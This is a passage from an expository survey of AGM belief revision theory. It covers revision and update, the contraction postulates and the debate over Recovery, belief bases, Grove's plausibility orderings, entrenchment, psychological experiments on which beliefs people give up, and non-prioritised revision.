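The condition is too strong in the swan case. Given s and e, r is equivalent to w, so Ann's belief set is also Cn({s, e, w}). Written this way, it splits into three unrelated parts, and only w concerns the bird's colour. The condition therefore requires Ann to keep s and e and give up r, even if she has good reasons for r and saw the bird poorly. The belief set does not record that she inferred w from s, e and r.

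The choice of atomic sentences also matters, as another of Parikh's examples shows. He believes that his children Vikram and Uma have gone to a movie together and are not home yet. Then he learns that Uma is home. If the atomic sentences are "Vikram is home" and "Uma is home", his beliefs about the two children are unrelated, and the condition requires him to keep believing that Vikram is out. If the atomic sentences are instead "Uma is home" and "they are both home or both out", he keeps his belief in the second and sensibly concludes that Vikram is home too. The condition protects the right beliefs only if the chosen vocabulary already reflects which matters are connected. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams also proved that the condition conflicts with the best-known postulates for repeated revision.

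### When the world has changed

So far Ann has been correcting or extending her beliefs about a world that stayed the same. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argue in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that the AGM postulates suit only this kind of belief change, which they call revision. They distinguish it from update, which brings beliefs up to date when the world changes. Most changes to databases are updates, such as recording that Joe's salary has gone up by 5%.

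The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose Ann believes that a table has either a book (b) or a magazine (m) on it, but not both. She may then learn about the book in two ways.

- Someone tells her that there is a book on the table. She should conclude that there is no magazine.
- Someone tells her that, in the meantime, somebody has put a book on the table. She should not conclude that there is no magazine, because one may have been there all along.

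In both cases b is compatible with K, so Vacuity requires her to add b and keep her belief that the two are not both there. She must then believe ¬m, which is right in the first case but wrong in the second. Ann initially considered two worlds possible, one with only a book and one with only a magazine. Revision discards the magazine world, whereas an update requires her to work out what each world would have become. The book world still has only a book, but the magazine world now has both, so she should consider both outcomes possible.

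Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, compares the postulates for revision and update when K is consistent. Closure, Success, Inclusion, Consistency, Extensionality and Superexpansion hold for both. For update, Vacuity weakens to the requirement that learning what one already believes changes nothing. In the strongest version of the theory of update, Subexpansion holds only for agents who have an opinion on every question. The main loss is therefore Preservation. When K is inconsistent, a consistent input restores consistency in a revision but not in an update.

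Bonanno represents revision and update in the same way. Both move from each world that the agent leaves open to the nearest worlds in which the new information is true. If the new information is that there is a book, an update moves from the world with only a magazine to the world with both. A revision moves to the world with only a book, which counts as nearest because it was already open. Bonanno concludes that the two operations are more alike than people usually suppose.

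One can also avoid the problem by attaching times to the sentences, as Katsuno and Mendelzon suggested. Ann then believes that exactly one of the two was on the table at noon. If she learns that a book was on it at noon, it follows that no magazine was. If she learns that a book was on it at one o'clock, nothing follows about the magazine. Both pieces of news are compatible with K, and Vacuity now gives the right answer in both cases.

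## Giving up a belief: contraction and the Recovery postulate

When Ann saw that the bird was not white, she replaced an old belief with a new one. People also drop beliefs without replacing them. Suppose Zoe finds out that Tom, her neighbour, often plays a recording of clucking hens. The clucking is no longer a reason to believe that there is a hen, but it is also no reason to believe that there is none, so she should have no view. AGM theorists call such a change a contraction and write K÷p for what is left of K after the agent gives up p.

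### The contraction postulates

There are six basic postulates.

1. Closure: K÷p = Cn(K÷p).
2. Inclusion: K÷p ⊆ K. She gains no beliefs.
3. Vacuity: if p ∉ K, then K÷p = K. Giving up something she does not believe changes nothing.
4. Success: if p is not a tautology, then p ∉ K÷p. Tautologies are exempt because every closed set contains them.
5. Extensionality: if p and q are logically equivalent, then K÷p = K÷q.
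6. Recovery: K ⊆ (K÷p)+p. If she gives up p and then simply adds it back, she regains all her old beliefs.

Inclusion is an idealisation. Zoe stopped believing in the hen because she learned about the recording, and K÷p does not include what she learned. Some theorists also doubt Success, since a person may refuse to give up beliefs that are not tautologies. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Recovery as the most debated postulate of belief change.

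Two supplementary postulates concern conjunctions.

7. Conjunctive overlap: (K÷p) ∩ (K÷q) ⊆ K÷(p ∧ q). A belief that would survive giving up p, and would also survive giving up q, survives giving up their conjunction.
8. Conjunctive inclusion: if p ∉ K÷(p ∧ q), then K÷(p ∧ q) ⊆ K÷p. If giving up the conjunction costs her p, she also loses everything that giving up p alone would have cost her.

In *AGM, Ranking Theory, and the Many Ways to Cope with Examples*, Spohn discusses Sven Ove Hansson's counterexample to Conjunctive overlap. A pupil believes that Accra and Bangui are both national capitals. If she names only Accra and the teacher glares at her, she stops believing that Accra is a capital but still believes that Bangui is, and so that at least one of them is. The same happens with the cities reversed if she names only Bangui. If she names both and the teacher glares, she may lose both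 beliefs and also the belief that at least one of the cities is a capital. Spohn replies that in this last case the glare makes her doubt each answer, so she performs two contractions, one for each city, whereas the postulate concerns a single contraction by the conjunction.

### Building a contraction

The postulates do not give Zoe a method for finding K÷p. Suppose she believes that there is a hen (p) and that it is Tuesday (t), and has no view on whether there is a dog (q), so that K = Cn({p, t}). To give up p, she must shrink K to a subset that does not imply p. Such a subset is maximal if adding any other member of K would make it imply p. Each maximal subset leaves open the worlds she already considered possible and exactly one world without a hen. There are four worlds without a hen, so there are four maximal subsets.

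| New world left open | Maximal subset of K that does not imply p |
|---|---|
| no hen, Tuesday, dog | Cn({t, p ∨ q}) |
| no hen, Tuesday, no dog | Cn({t, p ∨ ¬q}) |
| no hen, not Tuesday, dog | Cn({p ↔ t, p ∨ q}) |
| no hen, not Tuesday, no dog | Cn({p ↔ t, p ∨ ¬q}) |

Alchourrón and colleagues build K÷p in three steps, which they call partial meet contraction.

1. Find all the maximal subsets of K that do not imply p.
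2. Select one or more of them, ideally those most worth keeping.
3. Let K÷p be the intersection of the selected subsets, that is, the beliefs they all contain.

If p is a tautology, no subset qualifies, and K stays the same. Zoe should select the two subsets that contain t, because Tom's recording has nothing to do with the day of the week. Their intersection is Cn({t}), so she still believes it is Tuesday and has no view on hens or dogs.

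If she selected only one subset, she would keep too much, and would have an opinion on everything once she learned that there is no hen. This is because any maximal subset M contains p ∨ q or p ∨ ¬q, whatever q is. If M lacks p ∨ q, then adding p ∨ q would make M imply p, so M contains (p ∨ q) → p, which is equivalent to p ∨ ¬q. Arló-Costa (2006), in *Rationally Choosing Beliefs*, points out that the principle of losing as little information as possible recommends selecting only one subset, so it cannot be what justifies partial meet contraction.

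If she selected all four subsets, she would keep too little. Their intersection is Cn({p → t}), so she would no longer believe that it is Tuesday. In general, selecting every subset preserves only the members of K that follow from ¬p. An agent who did this and then learned ¬p would be left with Cn({¬p}), like the forgetful agent of the previous section. Selecting every subset is still useful as a building block. *In praise of full meet contraction* (2006) shows that one can reproduce any plausible contraction by p by applying this operation to a different, suitably chosen sentence. In Zoe's case the sentence is "if it is Tuesday, there is a hen". It is false in just the two worlds that she should add, so giving it up this way leaves Cn({t}).

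Alchourrón and colleagues proved that an operation satisfies the six basic postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction. It satisfies all eight if and only if the selected subsets are always the best according to some transitive ranking. Arló-Costa notes that there may be no best subset if the agent's standards, such as simplicity and coherence, conflict. The agent can then select every subset that no other subset is better than, but this may violate Conjunctive inclusion.

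### From contraction to revision and back

Two equations connect contraction with revision. The Levi identity defines revision as giving up ¬p and then adding p:

K∗p = (K÷¬p)+p.

The Harper identity defines contraction as keeping the old beliefs that would survive learning ¬p:

K÷p = K ∩ K∗¬p.

If Zoe learned that there is no hen, she would still believe that it is Tuesday, so K∗¬p = Cn({¬p, t}). The intersection of K and K∗¬p is Cn({t}), the result reached above. When she gives up p, she leaves open both her old worlds and those she would leave open on learning that there is no hen.

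The Levi identity turns any operation that satisfies the first five contraction postulates into a revision that satisfies the six basic revision postulates. Alchourrón and colleagues also proved that the Harper identity turns any such revision into a contraction that satisfies all six contraction postulates, including Recovery. Under the Levi identity, Superexpansion corresponds to Conjunctive overlap, and Subexpansion to Conjunctive inclusion.

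Recovery makes no difference to which revisions are possible. Several contractions can yield the same revision, and the one that satisfies Recovery keeps the most beliefs. Any contraction K÷p is a subset of K, by Inclusion. It is also a subset of (K÷p)+¬p, which is K∗¬p by the Levi identity. So K÷p is always a subset of K ∩ K∗¬p, the contraction given by the Harper identity.

### Why Recovery holds

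Partial meet contraction satisfies Recovery because it never removes certain conditionals. Suppose p and q are in K, p is not a tautology, and M is a maximal subset of K that does not imply p.

1. p → q is in K, because it follows from q.
2. Suppose p → q is not in M. Since M is maximal, adding p → q would make it imply p.
3. So M implies (p → q) → p.
4. ((p → q) → p) → p is a tautology, known as Peirce's law. So M implies p, which contradicts the choice of M.
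5. Hence p → q is in every such M, and therefore in K÷p.
6. Adding p to K÷p gives q, by modus ponens.

Since q could be any member of K, adding p back restores all of K. If p is a tautology or is not in K, contraction changes nothing, so there is nothing to recover. The same result follows more quickly from possible worlds, because giving up p adds only worlds where p is false, and adding p back removes them all.

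### Cleopatra and George

Sometimes this is just what should happen. Fermé and Hansson (2018), in *Criticism of the Model*, illustrate Recovery with a man who believes that he has his latchkey, does not find it in his usual pocket, and stops believing that he has it. Half a second later he finds the key, and his beliefs are again what they were at the start.

Hansson (1991), in *Belief contraction without recovery*, was among the early critics of the postulate. In one of his two best-known cases, Ann reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son (s) and a daughter (d). A friend tells her that the book is a novel, so she gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child (s ∨ d), and with it s and d. Then a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Ann should now believe s ∨ d without any view on whether the child was a son or a daughter. But Recovery requires her to have kept (s ∨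 d) → s and (s ∨ d) → d when she gave up s ∨ d, so when she adds s ∨ d she again believes that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter.

In the other case, Ann believes that a man called George is a mass murderer (m), and therefore that he is a criminal (c). She gives up c, and so m as well. Later she learns that George is a shoplifter.

1. c → m was in K, because it follows from m, and it survives the contraction.
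2. "George is a shoplifter" entails c.
3. So she believes m again.

Suppose Ann believes that George is a mass murderer, and then gives up the belief that he is a criminal. Recovery implies that if she later comes to believe he is a shoplifter, she must also believe again that he is a mass murderer.

Reinhard Niederée proved that the problem extends to matters on which the agent never had a view. Suppose Zoe believes that there is a hen in the yard (p) and has no opinion on whether there is a dog there (q). If she gives up p ∨ q, then under Recovery she keeps (p ∨ q) → p, which is equivalent to q → p. If she then sees a dog, she must conclude that there is also a hen.

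### Did Ann give up more than one thing?

Several defenders of Recovery reply that these stories involve more than a single contraction. Stephen Murray Glaister holds that Ann gives up three sentences at once in the Cleopatra case: s ∨ d, s ∨ ¬d and ¬s ∨ d. The last two are equivalent to the troublesome conditionals (s ∨ d) → s and (s ∨ d) → d, so nothing remains that could restore her beliefs about the son and daughter.

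Spohn gives a similar account of George and explains why Ann would give up more. In his version a district attorney says there is no evidence that George is a criminal, which a listener naturally understands to mean "let alone a murderer". Ann therefore gives up m first, which leaves open that George is a lesser criminal, and then c, which leaves open that he is innocent. After both steps she no longer believes c → m. In special circumstances, however, she should keep it. For example, if the only crime in question is a murder, and George either committed it or did nothing wrong, news of his arrest should restore her belief that he is a murderer.

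Chopra, Ghose and Meyer, in *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery*, instead make Recovery depend on who supplied the information. They hold that it applies when both messages come from the same source but need not otherwise. If the friend who called the book a novel admits to having confused it with another, Ann has lost her reason for doubting the book and should believe it again. This fits the cases well, but K÷p does not record sources, so the postulate as it stands cannot express this distinction.

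Bonanno (2023), in *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals*, proposes another reading, in which K÷p contains what the agent believes now and also believes on the supposition that p is false. Recovery is then natural, because an agent who drops a supposition returns to her original beliefs. Bonanno grants that the postulate is more open to question if contraction is an actual change of mind, as it is for Ann.

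Spohn concludes that intuitions about examples cannot refute a postulate, since one can always redescribe what the agent did. If so, the latchkey example cannot support Recovery either. Spohn accepts Recovery because it follows from his theory, which measures firmness of belief in whole numbers.

Makinson traced the problem to the words "only because". Ann believes that George is a criminal only because she believes that he is a murderer, and a belief set does not represent this dependence. For "naked" theories, which are sets of sentences without any structure of reasons, Makinson thought that Recovery had no intuitive counterexamples. Hansson answered that actual beliefs always have such a structure, so nobody has intuitions about naked theories, and the postulate has no confirming examples there either. Spohn defends Recovery but thinks the cases show that it makes little sense to study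 contraction on naked theories at all.

### Closed sets without Recovery

One could drop Recovery, which would leave the operations Makinson called withdrawals. One of these removes every belief except the logical truths whenever any belief is given up, so some other condition is needed to prevent needless losses.

Hansson's proposal, core-retainment, allows an agent who gives up p to lose another belief only if it helps to imply p. More exactly, if q is in K but not in K÷p, then some belief set K′ ⊆ K does not contain p, although K′+q does. Given the other postulates, this entails Recovery, although it seems much weaker. If the agent loses p → q, then some K′ that does not contain p must imply p when p → q is added. But then K′ contains (p → q) → p, and so by Peirce's law it contains p, which is a contradiction. Core-retainment therefore protects every conditional in K of the form p → q.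 *Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (2024) derives Recovery from a similar principle even in a logic where a contradiction does not entail everything.

Some information may be of no value to the inquirer, so Levi would minimise only the loss of valuable information. He therefore lets the agent choose from a larger family of sets, the closed subsets of K that would settle every question if she added ¬p. Recovery can then fail, but Fermé and Hansson object that the family is so large that she could again give up everything.

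Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied severe withdrawal, which uses entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how reluctantly the agent would give them up. An agent who gives up p keeps only the beliefs more entrenched than p. When Ann gives up c, she therefore also loses c → m, unless she holds that conditional more firmly than c, as she might if murder were the only crime in question. Severe withdrawal thus handles both versions of the George story well.

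Severe withdrawal handles unrelated beliefs badly, because it keeps a belief only if that belief is held more firmly than the one being given up. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a scholar believes that her car is parked in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but that would require her to hold each more firmly than the other, which is impossible. If she is surer about Shakespeare, then giving up that belief forces her to give up her belief about the car as well.

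*Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal* (Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2016) reports that Sten Lindström and Wlodek Rabinowicz treated the AGM operation and severe withdrawal as two extremes between which any reasonable contraction should lie. Nobody has found a plausible contraction for closed belief sets that violates Recovery, and the Stanford Encyclopedia still lists finding one as an open problem.

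### Belief bases

Zoe's belief set contains "there is a hen or a dog in the yard" only because it contains "there is a hen". A belief base A is a set of sentences that need not contain its own consequences. It holds the beliefs that the agent has independently, and the rest of Cn(A) is derived from them. To give up p, Zoe applies partial meet contraction to A, using the maximal subsets of A that do not imply p. She then automatically loses any derived belief that the remaining base does not imply.

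Ann's base in the Cleopatra case is {s, d}. Each member implies s ∨ d, so to give up s ∨ d she has to remove both. The conditional (s ∨ d) → s was never in the base, and nothing left in the base supports it. When she adds s ∨ d back, she believes only that Cleopatra had a child, so Recovery fails, which is the right result.

Bases still allow beliefs to return when they ought to. Spohn discusses someone who believes that Jim has quit smoking, which amounts to believing that he smoked in the past and that he does not smoke now. If she comes to doubt the first, she keeps the second, and when the doubt passes she again believes that he quit. A base that contains the two beliefs as separate members gives this result. Spohn contrasts this with the belief that John won a certain race. No part of that belief could survive doubts about whether there was a race at all, so it does not return when the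 doubts pass. A base that contains only "John won the race" gives this result too.

Recovery was meant to prevent needless loss of beliefs from closed sets, and Hansson's Relevance postulate does this for bases. It requires that if contracting a base A by p removes q, then some subset of A that contains A÷p does not imply p but would if q were added. Hansson proved that Relevance, Success, Inclusion and Uniformity together characterise partial meet contraction on bases. Uniformity requires contraction by two sentences to give the same result if exactly the same subsets of A imply them. Relevance does not guarantee Recovery for bases, because p → q need not be a member of A.

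A base also contains information that a belief set lacks about how beliefs would change. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy (p) and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it (q). Abe's base is {p, q} and Bob's is {p, p ↔ q}. These have the same consequences, so Abe and Bob have the same belief set. Then both learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Abe's base becomes {¬p, q}, so he still believes that Smith will vote for it, but Bob's becomes {¬p, p ↔ q}, so he now believes that she will not.

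Bases can also be inconsistent in different ways, whereas there is only one inconsistent belief set. Suppose Zoe's base is {p, ¬p, t}, because she has accepted two conflicting reports about the hen. Its maximal consistent subsets are {p, t} and {¬p, t}, and if she keeps what they share, she still believes that it is Tuesday. If she had first closed her beliefs under consequence, she would have believed every sentence, and t would have had no special status. For the same reason, she can revise a base by adding the new information first and restoring consistency afterwards, which is impossible with a closed set. This helps make sense of Harman's advice to isolate a contradiction, but only if she does not treat everything in Cn(A) as a belief in the meantime.

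The drawback of using bases is that wording matters. The bases {p, t} and {p ∧ t} have the same consequences, but if Zoe gives up p, her belief about the hen, the first base leaves her believing that it is Tuesday and the second leaves her with neither belief. A theorist who uses bases therefore needs to know which sentences are in the agent's base as well as what she believes.

A theory that uses closed sets still needs this information. Abe and Bob also leave open the same possible worlds, so a KD45 model represents their beliefs identically. AGM theorists represent the difference by giving the two men different selections among the maximal subsets of their shared belief set. Abe's selection ensures that he keeps q when he gives up p, but only his base shows that he does so because his belief in q never rested on p.

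## Plausibility orderings: what decides which beliefs are given up

Abe and Bob have the same beliefs about the steel subsidy, but they would give up different ones. Both leave open only the world in which the party supports the subsidy and Smith votes for it. Of the worlds they have ruled out in which the party opposes the subsidy, Abe finds the one where Smith votes for it more plausible, and Bob the one where she does not. AGM theorists represent this difference with a plausibility ordering, which ranks all the possible worlds, with ties allowed, and puts those the agent leaves open at the top.

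Lin breaks the use of such an ordering into three steps. When the agent learns p, she

1. rules out every world in which p is false,
2. finds the most plausible of the remaining worlds and rules out the others,
3. believes whatever is true in all the worlds that are left.

K∗p contains the sentences that are true in all the best p-worlds, where a p-world is a world in which p is true. If p is compatible with K, the best p-worlds are the open p-worlds, and revision is the same as expansion.

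Adam Grove introduced the construction in 1988 in a geometrical form, modelled on Lewis's theory of counterfactual conditionals such as "if it had rained, the match would have been off". The open worlds form the smallest of a series of nested regions, which Grove called spheres. Each larger sphere adds less plausible worlds, and the largest contains every world. To revise by p, the agent finds the smallest sphere that contains a p-world and leaves open only the p-worlds in it. Spheres and plausibility orderings carry the same information, since each sphere contains the worlds down to some level of the ranking.

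The construction also requires every consistent p to have some best p-worlds. This always holds if there are finitely many worlds. With infinitely many, for every p-world there might be another that is more plausible, in which case step 2 would rule out all of them and the agent would believe everything.

### The swan, with numbers

Ann believed that the bird in the trap was a swan (s) and European (e), and that if it was a European swan it was white (w). Call this conditional the law. Suppose she ranks the eight possible worlds as follows, with 0 as the most plausible.

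| Rank | Worlds |
|---|---|
| 0 | a white European swan |
| 1 | a swan from outside Europe, white or not |
| 2 | a European bird that is not a swan, white or not |
| 3 | a European swan that is not white; a bird that is neither European nor a swan, white or not |

Ann then sees that the bird is not white. No world of rank 0 fits this, and only one world of rank 1 does. In that world, the bird is a non-white swan from outside Europe, so K∗¬w = Cn({s, ¬e, ¬w}). Ann still believes that the bird is a swan, but she gives up the belief that it is European. She keeps the law, since a bird from outside Europe cannot violate it.

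The same ranking determines what she would have believed if she had learned something else. If she had learned that the bird was European and not white, the best worlds would have had rank 2, and she would have concluded that it was not a swan. She would have given up the law only if she had learned that the bird was a European swan and not white.

Now suppose she ranks the worlds differently. Rank 1 contains only the world where the bird is a European swan that is not white, and every other world has rank 2, except the one where the bird is a white European swan. When she learns that the bird is not white, she still believes that it is a European swan, and she gives up the law. The postulates permit either ranking.

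### Grove's theorem

Grove proved that a revision operation satisfies all eight postulates if and only if, for each belief set K, some plausibility ordering generates its revisions of K in this way. Most of the postulates are easy to check for a given ordering. For example, Success holds because step 1 leaves only p-worlds. Subexpansion, which requires that (K∗p)+q ⊆ K∗(p ∧ q) if ¬q ∉ K∗p, depends on the ranking.

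1. Since ¬q is not in K∗p, q is true in at least one of the best p-worlds. Call it u.
2. Let v be any best (p ∧ q)-world. Since u is also a (p ∧ q)-world, v is at least as plausible as u.
3. As a best p-world, u is at least as plausible as every p-world. So v is too, which makes v a best p-world in which q is true.
4. Any sentence in (K∗p)+q is true in all the best p-worlds in which q is true. By line 3 it is true in all the best (p ∧ q)-worlds, so it is in K∗(p ∧ q).

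Line 3 relies on transitivity, which means that if v is at least as plausible as u, and u is at least as plausible as a third world, then v is at least as plausible as that third world.

To prove the other half of the theorem, one recovers a ranking from an operation that satisfies the postulates. With finitely many atomic sentences, this takes only a series of comparisons. For any two worlds, some sentence is true in exactly those two. If the agent would consider the first world possible after learning that sentence, the first ranks at least as high as the second. Superexpansion and Subexpansion guarantee that all these comparisons fit into a single ranking.

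The six basic postulates alone require much less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a revision operation satisfies them exactly when it assigns to each consistent p some non-empty set of p-worlds, which must be the open p-worlds if there are any. An agent could then choose these worlds separately for each p, whereas the last two postulates require all her choices to follow a single ranking.

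The ranking need not be sensible. The forgetful agent, who loses all her old beliefs whenever she learns something that contradicts one of them, has a ranking with two levels: her open worlds have rank 0 and all others have rank 1.

### Ranking beliefs instead of worlds

A ranking of worlds also determines how entrenched each belief is. The entrenchment of a sentence is the rank of the most plausible world in which it is false. On Ann's first ranking, e has entrenchment 1, s has 2 and the law has 3, so e is the least entrenched and the law the most. On her second ranking, the law has entrenchment 1, and s and e both have 2.

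In 1988, Gärdenfors and Makinson ranked sentences directly by entrenchment and set five conditions on the ranking. The notation p ≤ q means that p is at most as entrenched as q, and p < q means that p is less entrenched than q.

1. Transitivity: if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
2. Dominance: if p entails q, then p ≤ q. An agent with closed beliefs cannot give up q and keep p.
3. Conjunctiveness: p ≤ (p ∧ q) or q ≤ (p ∧ q). To give up a conjunction, she has to give up at least one of its parts.
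4. Minimality: if K is consistent, the sentences outside K are exactly those at the bottom of the ranking.
5. Maximality: only tautologies are at the top.

The first three conditions imply that any two sentences are comparable. By Conjunctiveness, p ≤ (p ∧ q) or q ≤ (p ∧ q). In the first case, (p ∧ q) ≤ q by Dominance, so p ≤ q by Transitivity. In the second case, q ≤ p by the same argument.

When an agent gives up p, where p is not a tautology, she keeps a belief q if and only if p < (p ∨ q), meaning that p ∨ q is more entrenched than p. The disjunction p ∨ q is false exactly in the ¬p-worlds where q is also false. So if it is more entrenched than p, q is true in all the best ¬p-worlds, which are the worlds she adds to her open ones.

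Suppose that Ann, with her first ranking, gives up w without accepting ¬w. Both w and e ∨ w have entrenchment 1, since both are false of a non-white swan from outside Europe, so she also gives up e. She keeps s, because s ∨ w has entrenchment 2. She also keeps w → e, because w ∨ (w → e) is a tautology, so e returns if she adds w back. The same reasoning applies to any belief she gives up, so contraction by entrenchment satisfies Recovery.

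Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that a contraction satisfies all eight postulates if and only if some entrenchment ranking generates it. Partial meet contraction yields the same operations when the ranking of maximal subsets is transitive. Each maximal subset of the beliefs that does not imply p adds one ¬p-world to the worlds the beliefs leave open, so choosing the best subsets amounts to choosing the best ¬p-worlds. The Levi identity turns these contractions into Grove's revisions.

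### What the theorems add

Theorems like these, which show that a set of postulates and a construction describe the same operations, are called representation theorems. Lin asks what they contribute to philosophy. One use is in the search for counterexamples, since any counterexample to the construction must violate one of the postulates, which are easier to test against cases. But a critic rarely needs the whole theorem for this. It is easy to show that partial meet contraction leads to Preservation, for instance, so a counterexample to Preservation is enough to refute the construction.

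The theorem's other use is to combine two kinds of support. The postulates gain support if people have tried hard to find counterexamples and failed. The construction gains support if it describes a procedure a rational agent could follow to change her mind. If both kinds exist, the theorem shows that they support a single theory. If the construction describes nothing an agent could sensibly do, the theorem adds nothing to the case for the postulates.

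Lin raises a problem for partial meet contraction. If the agent ranks the maximal subsets by how good each would be as her new belief set, she selects the best and keeps only what they have in common, but this common part may not itself be among the best candidates. Gärdenfors ranked the subsets by "epistemic importance" instead, and Lin replies that we still need an explanation of what this is and why contraction should follow it. Ranking worlds avoids the first problem, because if Ann finds several worlds equally plausible, she has a reason to suspend judgement between them.

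Even if the procedure is rational, an agent need not follow it. Lin points out that one would also have to show that no other rational procedure leads to a different kind of revision.

It also matters whether the ranking exists independently of the revisions it is supposed to explain. Caie thinks entrenchment is best defined by its role in contraction. If so, "Ann gave up e because it was her least entrenched belief" means little more than that she was disposed to give it up. Grove's theorem then shows that her dispositions fit together, but not whether she has good reasons for them.

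### Where the ranking comes from

Gärdenfors proposed giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value. Laws of nature explain more than single facts, so an agent should generally keep the law. Ann's first ranking follows this advice, but she might have good reason to use the second. If she ringed the bird herself as a chick in a Swedish swan's nest, she should conclude that some European swans are not white.

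The aims of an inquiry can also favour some rankings over others. Lin considers the question whether all ravens are black. A sceptic who ranks all worlds equally satisfies the postulates, but she believes only what she has observed and its consequences, so she never generalises. Suppose someone else ranks as least plausible the worlds in which the first hundred ravens are black and a later one is not. After seeing a hundred black ravens, she believes that all are black, and she gives this up if she sees one that is not. She eventually settles on the right answer whatever colour the ravens are, whereas the sceptic never does if all of them are black. This argument for a particular kind of ranking appeals to success in finding the truth, which the postulates do not mention.

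### Which beliefs people give up

Psychologists have tested whether people rank rules above facts. *Belief Change as Propositional Update* (Elio and Pelletier, 1997) illustrates the choice with an example. You believe that a colleague always stays at a certain hotel when she is in New York and the Rangers have a home game, that she is in New York this weekend, and that the Rangers are playing at home. The hotel tells you that she is not there. You can give up the rule about the hotel or one of the two facts.

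In three experiments, participants accepted a conditional, a fact and the conclusion that followed from them, and were then told something that contradicted the conclusion. Giving up either the conditional or the fact would have restored consistency. Participants gave up the conditional more readily, especially when the problem told a story instead of using symbols. Two more experiments tested four formal definitions of minimal change, and people followed none of them. They preferred to keep only those initial sentences that had the same definite truth value throughout the initial and the new information.

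*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar preference in three online experiments. In one problem, the rule is that worried people find it difficult to concentrate, but a worried person concentrates without difficulty.

- In the first experiment, 62 people each explained nine such contradictions. Of the 499 explanations that the researchers could classify, 83% changed or rejected a rule, for example by suggesting that people with good coping strategies can concentrate despite their worries. The other 17% rejected a fact.
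- In the second, 60 people received explanations of this kind, supposedly from a trustworthy source, and decided which sentences to keep, alter or discard. In 86% of the classifiable answers they changed a rule or more than two sentences. The explanations already described exceptions to the rules, so this result is less surprising than the first.
- In the third, the researchers replaced each general rule with several separate statements about particular cases, and 60 new participants made the same decisions. In 67% of the classifiable answers they changed more than consistency required. In the two simpler kinds of problem, one change would have been enough, and the averages were 2.14 and 2.87. In the hardest kind, two would have been enough, and the average was 3.81.

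These results count against a general preference for keeping rules, but the rules tested were everyday ones, not laws of nature, and people can easily think of exceptions to them. The surer people are of a rule beforehand, the less ready they are to reject it, as one would expect if entrenchment depends on the particular belief and not on its logical form. Elio and Pelletier also acknowledge that their participants were told to accept the sentences, which is not the same as believing them. The participants had no evidence for either the rule or the fact, whereas Ann may have plenty for both.

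The experiments do not refute the eight postulates either. Some ranking would lead a person to give up the rule, and another would lead her to give up the fact. The forgetful agent satisfies the postulates while giving up far more than any participant did. The extra changes in the third experiment may have been reasonable, since anyone who learns that worried people can have coping strategies has some reason to doubt every instance of the rule. To test Grove's theorem on people, one would have to ask the same person what she would believe on learning p and on learning p ∧ q, and check whether her answers fit a single ranking.

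### Other logics and weaker orderings

Grove's theorem concerns classical logic. Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald (2021), in *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically*, extended it to every logic whose consequence relation satisfies the three conditions on Cn. In the general version any two worlds are still comparable, but the ordering may not be transitive. An agent could prefer u to v, v to x, and x to u. In classical logic the postulates exclude this, because she might learn that the actual world is one of these three, and she would then have no best world to leave open. Some logics have no sentence that expresses this. One is Horn logic, whose sentences are conjunctions of rules of the form "if A and B, then C". Falakh and colleagues show that a transitive ordering can always be found in logics with "or". Grimaldi, Martinez and Rodriguez (2026), in *An Abstract Worlds Semantic Framework for Belief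 Change Operators*, state the postulates for sets of worlds instead of sentences, with no assumptions about what the worlds are, and then apply the results to particular logics.

Other theorists keep classical logic and weaken the ordering. The assumption that Ann can compare any two worlds, however unrelated, is a strong one. Lin explains that if she can leave some pairs unranked, the matching postulates include Closure, Success, Extensionality and Consistency, but not Vacuity or Subexpansion. Two weaker principles replace them. First, if she would believe q on learning p, then on learning p and q together she would still believe everything she would have believed on learning p alone. Second, if she would believe something on learning p, and would also believe it on learning q, then she would believe it on learning p ∨ q.

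In *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, Booth and Varzinczak (2026) give each world a range of ranks instead of a single one. One world is then more plausible than another only if its whole range is better than the other's. Suppose Zoe believes only that if her neighbour Tom is at home, his car is in the drive. In the table, adapted from their example, lower numbers again mean more plausible worlds.

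| World | Range of ranks |
|---|---|
| Tom at home, car in the drive | 0 to 1 |
| Tom out, car in the drive | 1 to 1 |
| Tom out, car gone | 0 to 3 |
| Tom at home, car gone | 2 to 3 |

At first Zoe rules out only the last world, in which Tom is at home without his car, because the range of the first is wholly better. Then she sees that the car is gone. This is compatible with her belief, so Vacuity requires her to keep it and conclude that Tom is out. But only the last two worlds now remain, and their ranges overlap, so neither is more plausible than the other and she leaves both open. She has lost a belief that what she saw did not contradict. Booth and Varzinczak note that requiring the open worlds to be more plausible than all the others restores Vacuity.

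## Must new information be accepted, and must compatible beliefs be kept?

When Zoe ranked worlds by ranges, she lost a belief that nothing she saw had contradicted. Vacuity forbids this, and Success requires an agent to believe whatever she learns. Both postulates seem obvious at first, but less so when applied to particular cases.

### Lunch with the King

Ann's five-year-old nephew tells her that he had lunch with King Charles today. She doesn't believe him, and nobody would call her irrational. Then she hears that the King visited a local school, and now she believes the boy. Booth and Varzinczak adapt this story from Eduardo Fermé. Success, p ∈ K∗p, rules out Ann's first reaction, since it requires her to believe the boy as soon as he speaks. (Moore sentences cause Success a different problem, since coming to believe one makes it false.)

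Theorists call a revision non-prioritised if it can reject the input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four kinds:

- Screened revision, which Makinson proposed in 1997, uses a set X of sentences that the agent will not give up once she believes them. Her core beliefs are the members of X that are in K. If p is consistent with them, she revises by p and keeps them all. Otherwise K stays as it is.
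- Credibility-limited revision uses a set C of credible sentences. If p is in C, the result is K∗p. Otherwise it is K.
- Semi-revision of a belief base adds p to the base and then restores consistency by giving up either p or some of the old beliefs, depending on which have more epistemic value.
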